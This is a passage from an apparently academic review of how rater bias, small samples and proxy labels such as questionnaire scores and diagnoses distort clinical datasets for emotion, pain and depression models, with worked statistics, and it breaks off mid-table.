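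In Alotaibi and colleagues' data on working physicians, those who underestimated pain had worked in emergency departments for an average of 7.5 years, compared with 7.3 for those who did not. The share of underestimated cases was 68% for physicians with up to five years of service, 70% for those with six to ten, and 76% for those with more than ten. The share rises with experience, as the theory predicts, but with so few cases the increase could easily be due to chance.

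Alotaibi and colleagues also link underestimation of pain to physicians under 35, which would contradict the theory, but their figures don't support the link. Physicians under 35 underestimated pain in 70% of cases, the same as the overall rate, and those aged 35 to 44 did so in 79%. The statistically significant result depends on three cases with physicians aged 45 or over, none of whom underestimated the pain.

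The gap between patients and clinicians is much better established than the claim that it grows with experience. Distrust is another possible cause. Participants who doubted that the expressions were genuine gave lower ratings in the first Geneva experiment, but not in the second.

### Eleven raters and one dementia dataset

The documentation for *DementiaBank-Emotion* is unusually open about how individual raters differed. Eleven raters labelled what people with Alzheimer's disease, and healthy people of similar age and sex, said about a drawing of a kitchen. They labelled each utterance as neutral or as one of six emotions: joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise or disgust.

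Four nursing researchers and a nurse practitioner rated the first of three batches of patients' speech. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.094. The lead researcher then held a calibration workshop, where the raters discussed difficult examples with a professor of psychiatry and the director of a memory care facility.

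One problem was that raters had reacted to words, so a patient who said in a flat voice that the children were "robbing" a cookie jar could receive an emotional label. The group agreed to give priority to tone of voice and to choose "neutral" when the voice was flat. They also agreed to label happy laughter as joy, and helpless laughter alongside a phrase such as "the poor mother" as sadness.

Kappa rose to 0.313 in the second batch, labelled by a mostly clinical panel, and fell to 0.231 in the third, labelled by a technical team that included computer scientists. The workshop probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much because each batch had different recordings and a different panel. The raters may also have agreed more because they were now making the same errors.

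Raters adjust to other people's opinions. After the first round of ratings in the Geneva experiments, Dirupo and colleagues showed participants two scores for each face, one presented as the patient's own and the other as the average of 20 medical practitioners. When participants rated the same faces again half an hour later, they tended to raise their ratings if either score had been higher than theirs. A workshop led by a senior clinician could similarly spread that clinician's habits to the whole panel.

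The team ran out of time to hold a workshop for the healthy speakers' recordings. Four people, two of whom had already worked on the patients' recordings, rated the same 740 utterances. The share they considered emotional ranged from 5% (about 37 utterances) for one rater to 26% (about 192) for another.

The raters' written comments suggest why. One experienced rater listened for changes from each speaker's usual way of talking, while a new rater relied 90% on the written guidelines and 10% on perception. The team excluded one of the two new raters, whose labels agreed poorly with the others', and the remaining three had a kappa of 0.254. The team kept the other new rater because excluding both would have left only two raters, which was too few.

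Finally, the team combined the raters' labels. They assigned a label to a patient's utterance if at least three of the five raters chose it, and to a healthy speaker's utterance if at least two of the three did. If "neutral" tied with an emotion, they chose the emotion. They used the raters' stated confidence to settle other ties and marked any remaining ties as ambiguous.

The rule for ties worked differently in the two groups. If two of a patient's five raters choose "joy", two choose "neutral" and one chooses "surprise", the label is "joy", although three of the five did not hear joy. The healthy speakers had three raters, so either at least two agreed or all three chose different labels, and "neutral" could not tie with a single emotion in this way. The rule could therefore add emotional labels to the patients' speech in cases that could not arise for the healthy speakers.

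### Why more emotion in patients may reflect the raters

After these steps, 16.9% of the patients' labelled utterances were emotional, compared with 5.7% of the healthy speakers'. The *DementiaBank-Emotion* team suggests that people with Alzheimer's disease remain emotionally responsive and may use laughter to cope when they can't find a word. This may be true, but the two groups differed in almost everything that happened to their recordings:

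| | Patients | Healthy speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Mostly clinical in the first two batches, technical in the third | Technical team |
| Labels per utterance | 5 | 3, after one exclusion |
| Calibration workshops | Yes | No |
| Ambiguous utterances left out | 137 of 752 | 9 of 740 |
| Emotional labels | 104 of 615 | 42 of 731 |

The ambiguous utterances can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 137 from patients were neutral and all nine from healthy speakers were emotional, 13.8% of the patients' utterances (104 of 752) would be emotional, twice the healthy speakers' 6.9% (51 of 740). If all 137 were emotional instead, the patients' share would be 32%. The 13.8% figure seems more plausible, because many of the omitted utterances were quiet, flat or very short, and some were a single word such as "chair".

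The choice of raters is a bigger problem. Two raters who listened to the same healthy speakers differed by 21 percentage points in how often they heard emotion, almost twice the gap between patients and healthy speakers. More raters like the one who heard emotion in 26% of utterances could have brought the healthy group much closer to the patients. If that rater was the one excluded, the exclusion lowered the share of healthy speakers' utterances labeled emotional.

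The guidelines also told raters that the speakers were dementia patients. Someone who knows this may hear frustration in a pause that would otherwise seem ordinary. The difference between the groups is highly statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't show whether the speakers or the raters caused it. Finding out would require the same people to rate both groups in random order without knowing who had dementia.

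### How earlier clips influence later ratings

Even one rater's standard can change within minutes. In *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*, Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025) examined 890,851 ratings of English podcast clips and 147,949 of Mandarin ones. Raters heard unrelated sentences in random order and scored each from 1 to 7 on three scales: calm to active, negative to positive, and weak to strong.

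The team compared each rating with the average that other people gave the same sentence, then looked at the rater's scores from the previous two minutes. Ratings tended to be lower than other people's when those recent scores were all 1s and 2s, and higher when they were all 6s and 7s. For example, a rater who had just given a 1, a 1 and a 2 on the negative-to-positive scale scored the next sentence about 0.7 points lower than other raters did. After middling scores, there was almost no difference.

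Martinez-Lucas and colleagues attribute this to affective priming, in which one emotional experience affects the next. But they define a rater's recent experience by that rater's own scores. Someone who scores everything low will give low scores after low scores, even if the earlier clips had no influence. The measured effect is therefore probably a mixture of the influence of earlier clips and the rater's general tendency to score low or high. Using other people's scores for the earlier clips, or comparing each rating with the rater's own average, would help to separate the two.

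Strong priming was also rare. On the negative-to-positive scale, well under 1% of the English ratings followed a run of three or more scores at the same extreme. Because clips came in random order, priming often raised some raters' scores and lowered others', and these effects cancelled out when the team averaged several raters. A hospital study is less protected from priming if one clinician rates every patient in order of arrival, or rates all the severely ill patients in one session and the healthy volunteers in another.

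The researchers also trained a model on the English data and tested it on sets of sentences whose labels they expected to be more or less biased by earlier clips, after matching the range of emotions in each set. Surprisingly, on the calm-to-active scale, the model's predictions matched the labels better in the most biased sets, even though human raters agreed with one another much less on the biased sets. The agreement between predictions and labels was 0.78 and 0.75 for the two most biased sets and 0.55 and 0.52 for the two least biased, where 1 is perfect.

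The team thinks the score is higher because priming pushes labels towards the extremes, which models predict more confidently. A developer could take the higher score to mean that the biased labels were better.

These experiments cover periods of minutes, but a clinician's standard could also change over months, for example after they move from a general ward to a burns unit. A single check at the start of a project wouldn't detect that change.

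### Language models as raters

A language model doesn't get tired and can rate thousands of transcripts for little money, but its labels may not agree with clinicians'. *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, April 2026) tested 25 openly available models on transcripts of 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. Trained research assistants had rated each patient on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which has ten items, each scored from 0 to 6.

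Most models came within about four or five points of the human total on average when they scored each item separately and a program added up the scores. Asking for the total directly was usually less accurate. GPT OSS 120B, for example, had an average error of 6.8 points with the direct method and 3.8 with the sum. Kebe and colleagues treat an error below six points as clinically acceptable.

One of the hardest items for the models was "apparent sadness", which a clinician judges partly from the patient's face and posture, while the models had only words. They did best on loss of appetite, which patients can report.

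The human labels limit this comparison. The research assistants had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on practice material before they started, which is a strict standard, but only one of them rated each interview. If an assistant became stricter over time, the later scores would contain that drift, and a model that reproduced them would look accurate. The average error also ignores direction, so it can't show whether a model scored one group of patients too low.

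Lin created 880 artificial raters by combining 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods. All of them rated the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared their ratings with the participants' self-reported PHQ-8 totals. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%.

This pool included some very poor raters, so the exact percentages depend on which raters Lin included. But even 44 raters with sensible settings disagreed with one another in 31% of cases, on average, about whether a participant had reached the threshold for depression.

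A model's severity can change whom it flags in screening. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked participants almost equally well. Each would score a randomly chosen person who was above the PHQ-8 threshold higher than one who was below it about 80% of the time. But Mistral gave much higher scores. Out of 100 people, of whom 30 were above the threshold, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss only one.

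The order of the answer letters has no clinical meaning, but when Lin reversed it, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by 21 percentage points in the median model. Larger models ranked people better, but their scores were no closer to the right level.

Adjusting each rater's threshold using 40 participants with known PHQ-8 scores raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut disagreement between raters from 40% to 20%. The raters still disagree because they rank people differently, which adjusting a threshold can't change. Differences in ranking also explain the low correlations among the Iranian nurses.

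Women in Lin's sample reported slightly more depression than men, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. However, 16% of the artificial raters rated men as more depressed, and 14% produced a statistically significant difference between men and women that the participants' own answers did not support. The raters also tended to flag talkative people as depressed more often than their PHQ-8 scores warranted. A model with this bias could overrate depression in groups that talk more in interviews and underrate it in groups that talk less.

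The patient's language can also matter. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same social media posts in English and in Chinese translation, with instructions in the matching language. Both models underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese. Xu and Hu suggest that the models absorbed different attitudes to mental illness from text in the two languages. Translation could also explain the difference, because the correct answers were for the English originals and a translated post may sound less desperate. The posts weren't patient interviews, so the result needs testing on people who speak Chinese with their doctors.

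Evidence on race is more limited. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* (2025) summarises an experiment by Bouguettaya and colleagues, who gave four language models psychiatric case descriptions that omitted, implied or stated the patient's race. The diagnoses stayed mostly the same, but the recommended treatment often changed when the patient was African American. As with pain scores and medication decisions, one kind of label can be much more biased than the other.

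Such experiments are easy with written cases, because researchers can change the patient's race and nothing else. Sets of real interviews rarely include enough people to compare groups reliably. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) compares a language model with a conventional classifier on DAIC-WOZ by gender and race, but only three of the Hispanic participants were depressed, so missing one of them would lower a model's detection rate for that group from 100% to 67%.

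## Diagnoses and questionnaire scores used as labels

Lin used participants' PHQ-8 totals as the correct answers when testing artificial raters. Kebe and colleagues used research assistants' ratings in the same way. Most clinical datasets rely on substitutes like these because no blood test or scan can show whether someone has depression or schizophrenia. They use a questionnaire total, a clinician's score or a diagnosis from the patient's records as the label, and any errors in the label become errors in the training data.

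### How the Hamilton scale works

The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, first published in 1960, is one of the most widely used measures of depression severity. A clinician interviews the patient and scores 17 items, such as low mood, guilt, insomnia and weight loss. *Improving the Accuracy and Reliability of Ratings on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (Kølbæk, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Danish version in which nine items run from 0 to 4 and eight from 0 to 2, for a maximum total of 52. Most items cover the previous three days, but the clinician scores slowed movement and agitation from the patient's behaviour during the interview.

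The scoring rules give some symptoms more weight than others. Constant weeping can add 3 or 4 points for low mood, while constant tiredness adds at most 2. The guilt item ranges from 1 point for self-reproach to 4 for hearing accusing voices, although a patient who hears voices doesn't necessarily feel guiltier than one who doesn't. Two patients can reach the same total with quite different symptoms, and a model trained on totals gets the same label for both.

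### Why clinicians disagree about the same patient

*Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009) looked for the causes of disagreement. Two raters separately interviewed each of 30 patients on the same day and explained their scores. Independent assessors then went through the explanations, transcripts and videotapes to find the main reason for each discrepancy. The examples in this table are invented:

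| Main reason for the discrepancy | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raters interpreted the same information differently | 39% | Both hear that the patient avoids friends, but only one considers it serious |
| Raters obtained different information | 30% | Only one asks whether the patient wakes before dawn |
| Raters used different scoring criteria | 27% | One gives 1 point for lying awake for an hour, the other gives 2 |
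| Raters noticed or remembered different things | 4% | Only one notices the patient wringing her hands |

Raters new to the scale did a third of the interviews, experienced raters who had not agreed on common scoring conventions did another third, and experienced raters who had agreed on them ("calibrated" raters) did the rest. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients, was 0.93 for the calibrated raters, 0.77 for the beginners and only 0.55 for the experienced but uncalibrated raters.

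With about ten patients in each group, the gap between 0.77 and 0.55 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that experience makes raters worse. The evidence for calibration is stronger, because the gap between 0.93 and 0.55 is larger and the calibrated raters had significantly fewer disagreements over scoring criteria.

Researchers often check labels by having several people rate the same recorded interview. Because every rater hears the same questions and answers, this method excludes differences between interviews, which accounted for 30% of the discrepancies in these results. Those differences remain in a dataset where each clinician interviews different patients, so the true reliability is probably lower than the published figure.

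Disagreement like this can create differences in the labels between demographic groups. If one clinic scores strictly and treats most of the older patients in a dataset, the strict scoring will look like an effect of age.

### What training can improve

Kølbæk and colleagues tested whether about five hours of video could teach hospital staff to use the scale. Their 110 participants included nurses, psychologists, doctors and social workers from psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. Everyone first scored a recorded interview without instruction. They then watched an hour-long introduction and scored five more interviews, each followed by a video explaining the correct scores. Eight trained raters had agreed on the correct scores in advance.

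Participants counted as accurate if they scored every item within one point of the correct score and their total was within six points of the correct total. The share of accurate participants rose from 43% to 70%. Agreement on loss of sexual interest, the least reliable item at the start, rose from 0.47 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither profession nor experience predicted who was accurate at the start, although staff in outpatient clinics did better than those on wards.

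The training worked less well for care workers, physiotherapists, occupational therapists and social workers, of whom only 48% were accurate at the end. The definition of accuracy is also generous, since two raters could both count as accurate if one scored a patient six points too high and the other scored the same patient six points too low.

The study had no untrained comparison group, and participants rated different interviews at each stage, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Kølbæk and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement lasted or whether participants could conduct an interview themselves. The training therefore dealt mainly with interpretation and scoring criteria, not with what raters fail to ask.

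NIHR Oxford Health Clinical Research Facility's *The Impact of Systematic Rater Training on IRR* (2025) describes a smaller pilot with simulated interviews. The facility developed the pilot because an antidepressant trial was using raters with little experience of psychiatric scales. One session had an intraclass correlation of 0.75, after the organisers excluded a rater who had left items blank. That is acceptable for many purposes, but it means about a quarter of the variation in scores did not come from differences between patients.

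### Racial differences in schizophrenia diagnoses

In the United States, doctors diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black people than in White people. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) found an overall odds ratio of 2.42. The odds are the number of people with the diagnosis divided by the number without it. If 20% of White patients at a clinic have the diagnosis, their odds are 20/80 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.42 would put the odds for Black patients at about 0.6, which means 38% would have the diagnosis, 1.9 times the percentage for White patients. In the general population, where schizophrenia is rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the percentages.

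Olbert and colleagues conclude that structured interviews, in which clinicians ask fixed questions and apply explicit rules, don't remove the gap, though they may reduce it slightly. The odds ratio was 1.77 in the 14 studies that used structured interviews and 2.43 in the 41 that didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two sets of studies also covered different patients, so assessing the same patients both ways would be a better test.

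*Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* (van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, 2024), a newer meta-analysis, reached a similar overall result, an odds ratio of 2.07. All seven studies that compared Black and White people using research instruments, rather than ordinary clinical diagnoses, found higher rates in Black people. But many of the underlying studies did not adequately control for other differences between the groups, and their results varied widely.

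### Bias, selection into care and hardship

In the US, the leading explanation has been that clinicians misdiagnose Black patients. Faber, Khanna Roy and colleagues (2023), in *The weaponization of medicine*, argue that clinicians with less empathy for Black patients see a sad person as "mad" and a frightened one as "paranoid". A patient with depression could then be diagnosed with schizophrenia. This is plausible, but the experiments they cite measured responses to other people's pain, not psychiatric diagnosis, and results on race and pain ratings are mixed.

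A gap can also appear when every diagnosis is correct. Suppose that in each of two equally large groups, 100 people have schizophrenia and 1,000 have depression. Everyone with schizophrenia reaches a clinic, but only half of the depressed White people and a quarter of the depressed Black people do:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| In care with schizophrenia | 100 | 100 |
| In care with depression | 500 | 250 |
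| Share with schizophrenia | 17% | 29% |
| Odds of schizophrenia | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The odds ratio is 2, about the same as in the meta-analyses, even though the two groups are equally ill. In practice, routes into care do differ, and Faber and colleagues report that Black people with early symptoms of psychosis often enter the medical system through contact with the police. This route would bring in people whose behaviour alarms others and miss those who are quietly depressed.

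But selection can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears outside clinics. *Neighborhood social vulnerability and racial disparities in schizophrenia spectrum disorder prevalence* (Anglin, Olfson and colleagues, 2025) used a national sample of 4,764 adults from ordinary households, whether or not they had ever sought treatment. Clinicians assessed all of them with a structured interview and found schizophrenia or a closely related disorder in 4.1% of Black and 1.2% of White participants, an odds ratio of 3.49 after adjustment for age and sex.

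Black Americans also face more poverty, discrimination and other hardships that may cause psychosis. When Anglin and colleagues adjusted for how disadvantaged each person's neighbourhood was, the odds ratio fell to 2.49 and was no longer statistically significant. But the confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 9.90, so a large gap could remain. *From Womb to Neighborhood*, a review of social causes, describes a similar pattern among people followed from birth in a Californian health plan. Black members had about three times the risk of White members, and 1.92 times the risk after adjustment for socioeconomic status.

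Neighbourhood is difficult to adjust for. UChicago Medicine's *Social vulnerability linked with mental health and substance use disorders* reports that schizophrenia-spectrum disorders were 17 times as common in socially vulnerable populations. Hardship may cause some of this illness, but illness can also make people lose their jobs and move somewhere cheaper. In that case, adjusting for neighbourhood partly removes a consequence of schizophrenia instead of a cause.

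Questionnaires about psychotic experiences, such as hearing voices, provide evidence that doesn't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. Black people scored higher than White people on these measures too. Van der Ven and colleagues put the difference at 0.10 standard deviations in their abstract but at about 0.23 in their detailed results. The smaller number matches their comparison of Black and Asian people, so it may be in the abstract by mistake.

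The evidence makes it unlikely that misdiagnosis accounts for the entire gap, but it doesn't rule out a substantial role for bias. In Psychiatric Times' *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2026), Mark Olfson, one of the household study's researchers, points to neighbourhood disadvantage as a possible explanation. He also warns that clinicians more readily diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients whose symptoms come from trauma or a mood disorder.

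A model trained on these diagnoses would learn any real difference together with the bias.

### Negative language in emergency notes

In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of bias in clinicians' notes. They collected the first emergency psychiatric note for each of 29,005 patients at a large US medical centre. Of these patients, 8,114 had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, and the rest had anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or a trauma-related disorder. A language model classified each sentence as negative, neutral or positive from the patient's point of view.

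On average, 28% of the sentences about patients with psychotic disorders were negative, compared with 22% of those about other patients. Black patients were more likely to have a psychotic disorder diagnosis, even after the team adjusted for age, sex, local income and other factors. When the team also adjusted for the share of negative sentences, being Black no longer significantly predicted the diagnosis.

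Valentine and colleagues treat negative language as a measure of patients' exposure to clinician bias. But a sentence can be negative because the patient is very ill, as in an accurate note that he is neglecting himself and threatening his neighbours. A clinician who already suspects schizophrenia may also ask more about strange or threatening behaviour, so the suspected diagnosis could influence the language as well as the reverse.

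The team argues that severe symptoms are a less likely explanation because the language model refused to label some of the most explicit sentences. This is a weak argument, since fewer than 1% of all sentences initially had no label. Black patients also had slightly fewer negative sentences than most other groups (6.6 on average). The share of negative sentences in their notes was among the highest because the notes were shorter. Short notes aren't necessarily hostile, but why clinicians wrote less about Black patients is an important question.

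The size of the effect is uncertain too. The unadjusted odds ratio for Black compared with White patients, calculated from the patient counts, is 2.1, but the published odds ratio before adjustment for negative language is only 1.10. The paper's fit statistics look like those of a linear regression, so its "odds ratios" may not be odds ratios in the usual sense.

### Judging blunted affect

Clinicians also judge how much emotion a patient shows. Blunted affect, also called flattened affect, is a common symptom of schizophrenia. *Instruments Measuring Blunted Affect in Schizophrenia* (Kilian, Asmal and colleagues, 2015) reviews ten instruments, eight of which rely on clinicians' ratings. In the studies that checked, raters agreed fairly well on the blunted-affect items, with agreement values from 0.75 to 0.92.

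Clinicians can agree closely that a patient's face is still without knowing why. Depression, Parkinson's disease and antipsychotic drugs can all reduce expression. A patient may also hold back because of cultural norms or distrust of the interviewer. If clinicians tend to mistake this reserve for blunted affect in one racial group, they could agree closely and still push that group's diagnoses towards schizophrenia. The review by Kilian and colleagues doesn't compare racial groups, so this remains a hypothesis.

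Asking patients about their own expression hasn't solved the problem. On one self-report version, answers to the expression questions were barely consistent with one another (0.44, where 1 is perfect), perhaps because people don't know how they look to others. One clinician-administered instrument instead counts gestures and spontaneous smiles. This leaves less room for interpretation, but clinicians still can't tell from a low count what caused it.

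Using diagnoses as labels can make the test of a face-analysis system circular. Suppose a clinician diagnoses schizophrenia partly because a patient's face seems blank, and a developer then trains a model to predict the diagnosis from video of that face. The model may score well by reproducing the clinician's impression. It may also learn to recognise stiffness caused by medication the patient received after the diagnosis.

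### When the same answer means different things

Self-report removes the clinician's judgment from the label, but a question can work differently in different groups. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying severity have the same expected score regardless of group. When a single item doesn't meet this condition, psychologists call the problem differential item functioning.

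If the PHQ-8 asked how often people had cried instead of how well they could concentrate, it could label equally depressed men and women differently. For example, 100 men and 100 women might be equally depressed and each score 8 on the other seven items. If 60 of the women but only 30 of the men scored 2 or 3 on the crying item, those 90 people would reach the threshold of 10, and the dataset would label twice as many women as men "depressed".

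A higher average for women wouldn't be enough to show that the item is faulty, because the women in a sample might really be more depressed. Researchers therefore compare people at the same severity. In a simple model,

expected answer = a + b × severity

where b is how strongly the answer depends on severity and a is the expected answer when severity is zero. If a is higher for women, they score higher on the item at every level of depression. If b differs, the gap changes with severity. To test for invariance, researchers fit the model with separate values for each group, then require the values to be equal and check whether the fit becomes clearly worse.

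Tests of the PHQ-9, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts to the PHQ-8, have mostly supported comparing scores between men and women and between racial groups in the United States. Tests of its English and Spanish versions have also been encouraging. Some researchers have found items that work differently across groups, but one such item usually shifts the total score only slightly, which matters most for people close to the threshold. Comparisons between age groups need particular care, because poor sleep and fatigue can come from physical illness or medication, both more common in older people.

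Questionnaires about psychosis may be less comparable. Van der Ven and colleagues describe research on the Prime screen, which asks about early signs of psychosis. Black people who were not at high clinical risk rated themselves at least as severely as people who were, possibly because questions about suspicion or being watched pick up real experiences of discrimination. This weakens the evidence from symptom questionnaires for a real difference in psychosis, although the clinicians who assessed risk may also have missed some cases.

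Invariance tests can also miss an error that affects every item. They usually estimate severity from the questionnaire itself, so they can only find items that are out of line with the others. If stigma leads one group to answer half a point too low, on average, on each of the eight PHQ-8 questions, its mean total score will be four points too low. The questionnaire could still pass the test, and the group would look less depressed than it is.

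### Why patients and clinicians give different scores

Some disagreement between patients and clinicians comes from the instruments, so both can answer accurately and still arrive at different severities. The PHQ-8 covers two weeks, while most items on the Danish Hamilton scale cover three days. The Hamilton scale also has three items on insomnia, while the PHQ-8 has one on sleep.

*Comparison of Self-Report and Clinician Ratings on Two Inventories of Depressive Symptomatology* removed much of this problem by using questionnaires with the same items for patients and clinicians. Among 544 outpatients with major depression in Texas, patients rated themselves an average of 2.2 points higher than clinicians did, on a scale from 0 to 84. The intraclass correlation between the two totals was 0.88. A quarter of the patients scored themselves at least six points higher than the clinician did, and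 another quarter scored themselves more than 1.7 points lower.

The gap between patients' and clinicians' scores was unrelated to age, sex or education, but it varied with race. Patients scored themselves higher than clinicians did by a median of 3 points among African Americans, 2 points among White patients and 0 points among Hispanic patients. On a shorter, 16-item version, the gap did not differ by race.

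These results are some evidence against large demographic differences, but two measures can agree and both be wrong. Clinicians learn about most symptoms by asking the patient, so someone who plays down their sadness may score too low on both. Agreement was weaker on items such as slowed movement and agitation, which a clinician can see even when the patient doesn't notice them.

Occupation and personality may also affect how patients' ratings of their depression differ from clinicians' ratings. In *Discrepancies between self-rated depression and observed depression severity*, Ma, Kang and colleagues (2021) compared self-rated PHQ-9 scores with clinician-rated Hamilton scores in depressed patients in China. They put both scores on a common scale and set aside 270 patients whose two scores were similar. Of the rest, 221 rated themselves as relatively more depressed than the clinician did,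 and 200 as relatively less. Working professionals had 2.89 times the odds of rating themselves as relatively more depressed. For people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, the odds were 7.08 times as high, though that estimate was very imprecise. More extraverted people tended to rate themselves as relatively less depressed.

This is direct evidence from patients that occupation is linked to differences between two kinds of label, but it doesn't show which label is wrong. Ma and colleagues call the first group "overreporting", which assumes that the clinician's score is correct. Professionals might exaggerate their symptoms, or they might seem so composed in an interview that clinicians underrate their symptoms. If the second explanation is right, a model trained on Hamilton scores would learn to underrate professionals' symptoms too.

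Clinicians' ratings and patients' self-reports often give similar estimates of a treatment's average benefit in a trial. *Self reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* pooled 91 trials with 7,250 participants. The benefit of therapy was 0.87 standard deviations by clinicians' ratings and 0.75 by patients' own. The two were practically the same in trials with general adult populations, but differed by 0.20 standard deviations in trials with specific groups, such as older adults, people with a physical illness and women with depression around childbirth. Some of those trials used questionnaires designed for the group, so the larger gap may be due to the questionnaires rather than the patients.

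Even when patients' and clinicians' scores have similar averages in a trial, they aren't interchangeable for a model that must assess one person at a time. Patients know whether they feel hopeless when they are alone, and may prefer to admit it on a form. Clinicians can compare a patient with hundreds of others and may notice slowed speech or a delusion that the patient believes is true. Either can misjudge what the other knows better, just as patients and nurses can both misjudge pain.

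## Why few patients and few raters make the bias worse

A larger dataset isn't necessarily less biased. According to *AffectNet* (2017), 12 annotators at the University of Denver labelled 450,000 photographs of faces, with one annotator per photograph. Chen and Joo found a tendency to call women "happy" in these labels. The same tendency appeared, with a smaller gap, in RAF-DB, where about 40 people labelled each image. If most raters expect women to look happy, adding a million photographs or a hundred raters with the same expectation would reproduce the bias.

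Liu and colleagues are therefore only partly right to blame the problems of medical datasets on their size, because a small dataset doesn't make its raters prejudiced. But with few patients, bias is harder to measure and a model can more easily learn accidental patterns. One person's habits can also end up in most of the labels when there are few raters.

### Too few people to measure a gap

Only the depressed participants in DAIC-WOZ count towards a model's detection rate. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* gives these numbers, leaving out people whose sex or race was not recorded:

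| Group | Participants | Depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 85 | 23 |
| Men | 101 | 19 |
| White | 78 | 21 |
| African American | 51 | 9 |
| Hispanic | 28 | 3 |

Suppose a model detects 18 of the 23 depressed women (78%) and 14 of the 19 depressed men (74%). The 95% margin of error for the difference between two such rates is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p is the detection rate in each group and n is the number of depressed people in it. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0074 + 0.0102) = 0.26, or 26 percentage points. The observed gap is about 5 points in favour of women, but the true gap could be anywhere from 31 points in their favour to 21 points in favour of men. If the model had detected one more man, the men would have had the higher rate.

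A fair model can also look unfair. A model that detects 76% of depressed people of each sex would still show a gap of 10 points or more in nearly half of all samples this size. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites earlier research in which ordinary sampling fluctuation reversed conclusions about fairness. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 560 depressed people of each sex, or roughly 5,000 interviews at the depression rates in the table.

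The table's count of 42 depressed participants may be too low. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 56. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) finds 24 depressed women and 19 depressed men in the training and development parts of the dataset, and another 14 depressed people in the test part. Because 42 is so close to the 43 in the training and development parts, the analysis may have counted the depressed people in the test part as not depressed. With all the depressed participants included, the margin in the example would still be about 22 points.

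Groups shrink quickly when researchers combine characteristics. Three racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 18 subgroups. The 33 depressed people in the three racial groups would average fewer than two per subgroup, and the three Hispanic people could appear in at most three of their six subgroups. *meval* (2025) presents a toolbox that compares a model's performance across subgroups and lets users set a minimum group size. The minimum prevents conclusions from one or two people, but it also leaves the model unchecked on the smallest groups.

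Standard statistical methods can fail with samples this small. The bootstrap, a common one, redraws people at random from the sample many times and measures how much the result varies. If a model detects all three depressed Hispanic participants, every redraw gives 100%, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. The Wilson interval, which *meval* uses for rates, gives a more sensible range of 44% to 100% for the same result.

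### Thousands of frames from 25 people

The UNBC-McMaster shoulder archive seems much larger, with 48,398 labelled frames. But they come from only 25 people, and frames of the same face are much alike. A standard formula estimates how many independent observations they are worth:

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

N is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per person, and r is the correlation between frames of the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The archive has about 1,936 frames per person. If r is 0.5, then n_eff = 48,398 / (1 + 1,935 × 0.5), which is about 50.

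The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the right value depends on what a researcher wants to estimate. The next table also shows the formula applied to three autism datasets that Liu and colleagues list, assuming each person has the same number of samples.

| Dataset | People | Samples | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster | 25 | 48,398 | 249 | 50 | 28 |
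| CALMED | 4 | 57,012 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| M-Ms | 15 | 37,127 | 149 | 30 | 17 |
| TIAD | 34 | 6,120 | 324 | 68 | 38 |

CALMED has the most samples but is equivalent to the fewest independent observations, while TIAD is equivalent to the most, with about a ninth as many samples, because it has more people. Filming the 25 shoulder patients for twice as long would leave their frames equivalent to about 50 independent observations at r = 0.5. Spreading the same number of frames over 50 patients would raise that to about 100.

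This matters when researchers compare groups. Green and colleagues measured differences between the sexes on a test set with 553 pain frames from 12 men and about 1,130 from 13 women. For a model that detects about 90% of pain frames, the margin of error for the difference would be 3 points if every frame were independent. With r = 0.5 and the pain frames spread evenly over the patients, it would be about 17 points. With that wider margin, a gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance, though it would look conclusive if the frames were treated as independent.

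### What extra raters can fix

Suppose that raters as a group score pain too low by b points, and that their individual severities vary around that shared error with a standard deviation of s. If k raters score each patient and the team averages their scores, the expected squared error is

b² + s²/k

This ignores other noise, such as drift. As an illustration, let b be 1 point and s be 2 points on a ten-point scale:

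| Raters (k) | Shared part (b²) | Individual part (s²/k) | Total | Typical error in points (square root of total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.2 |
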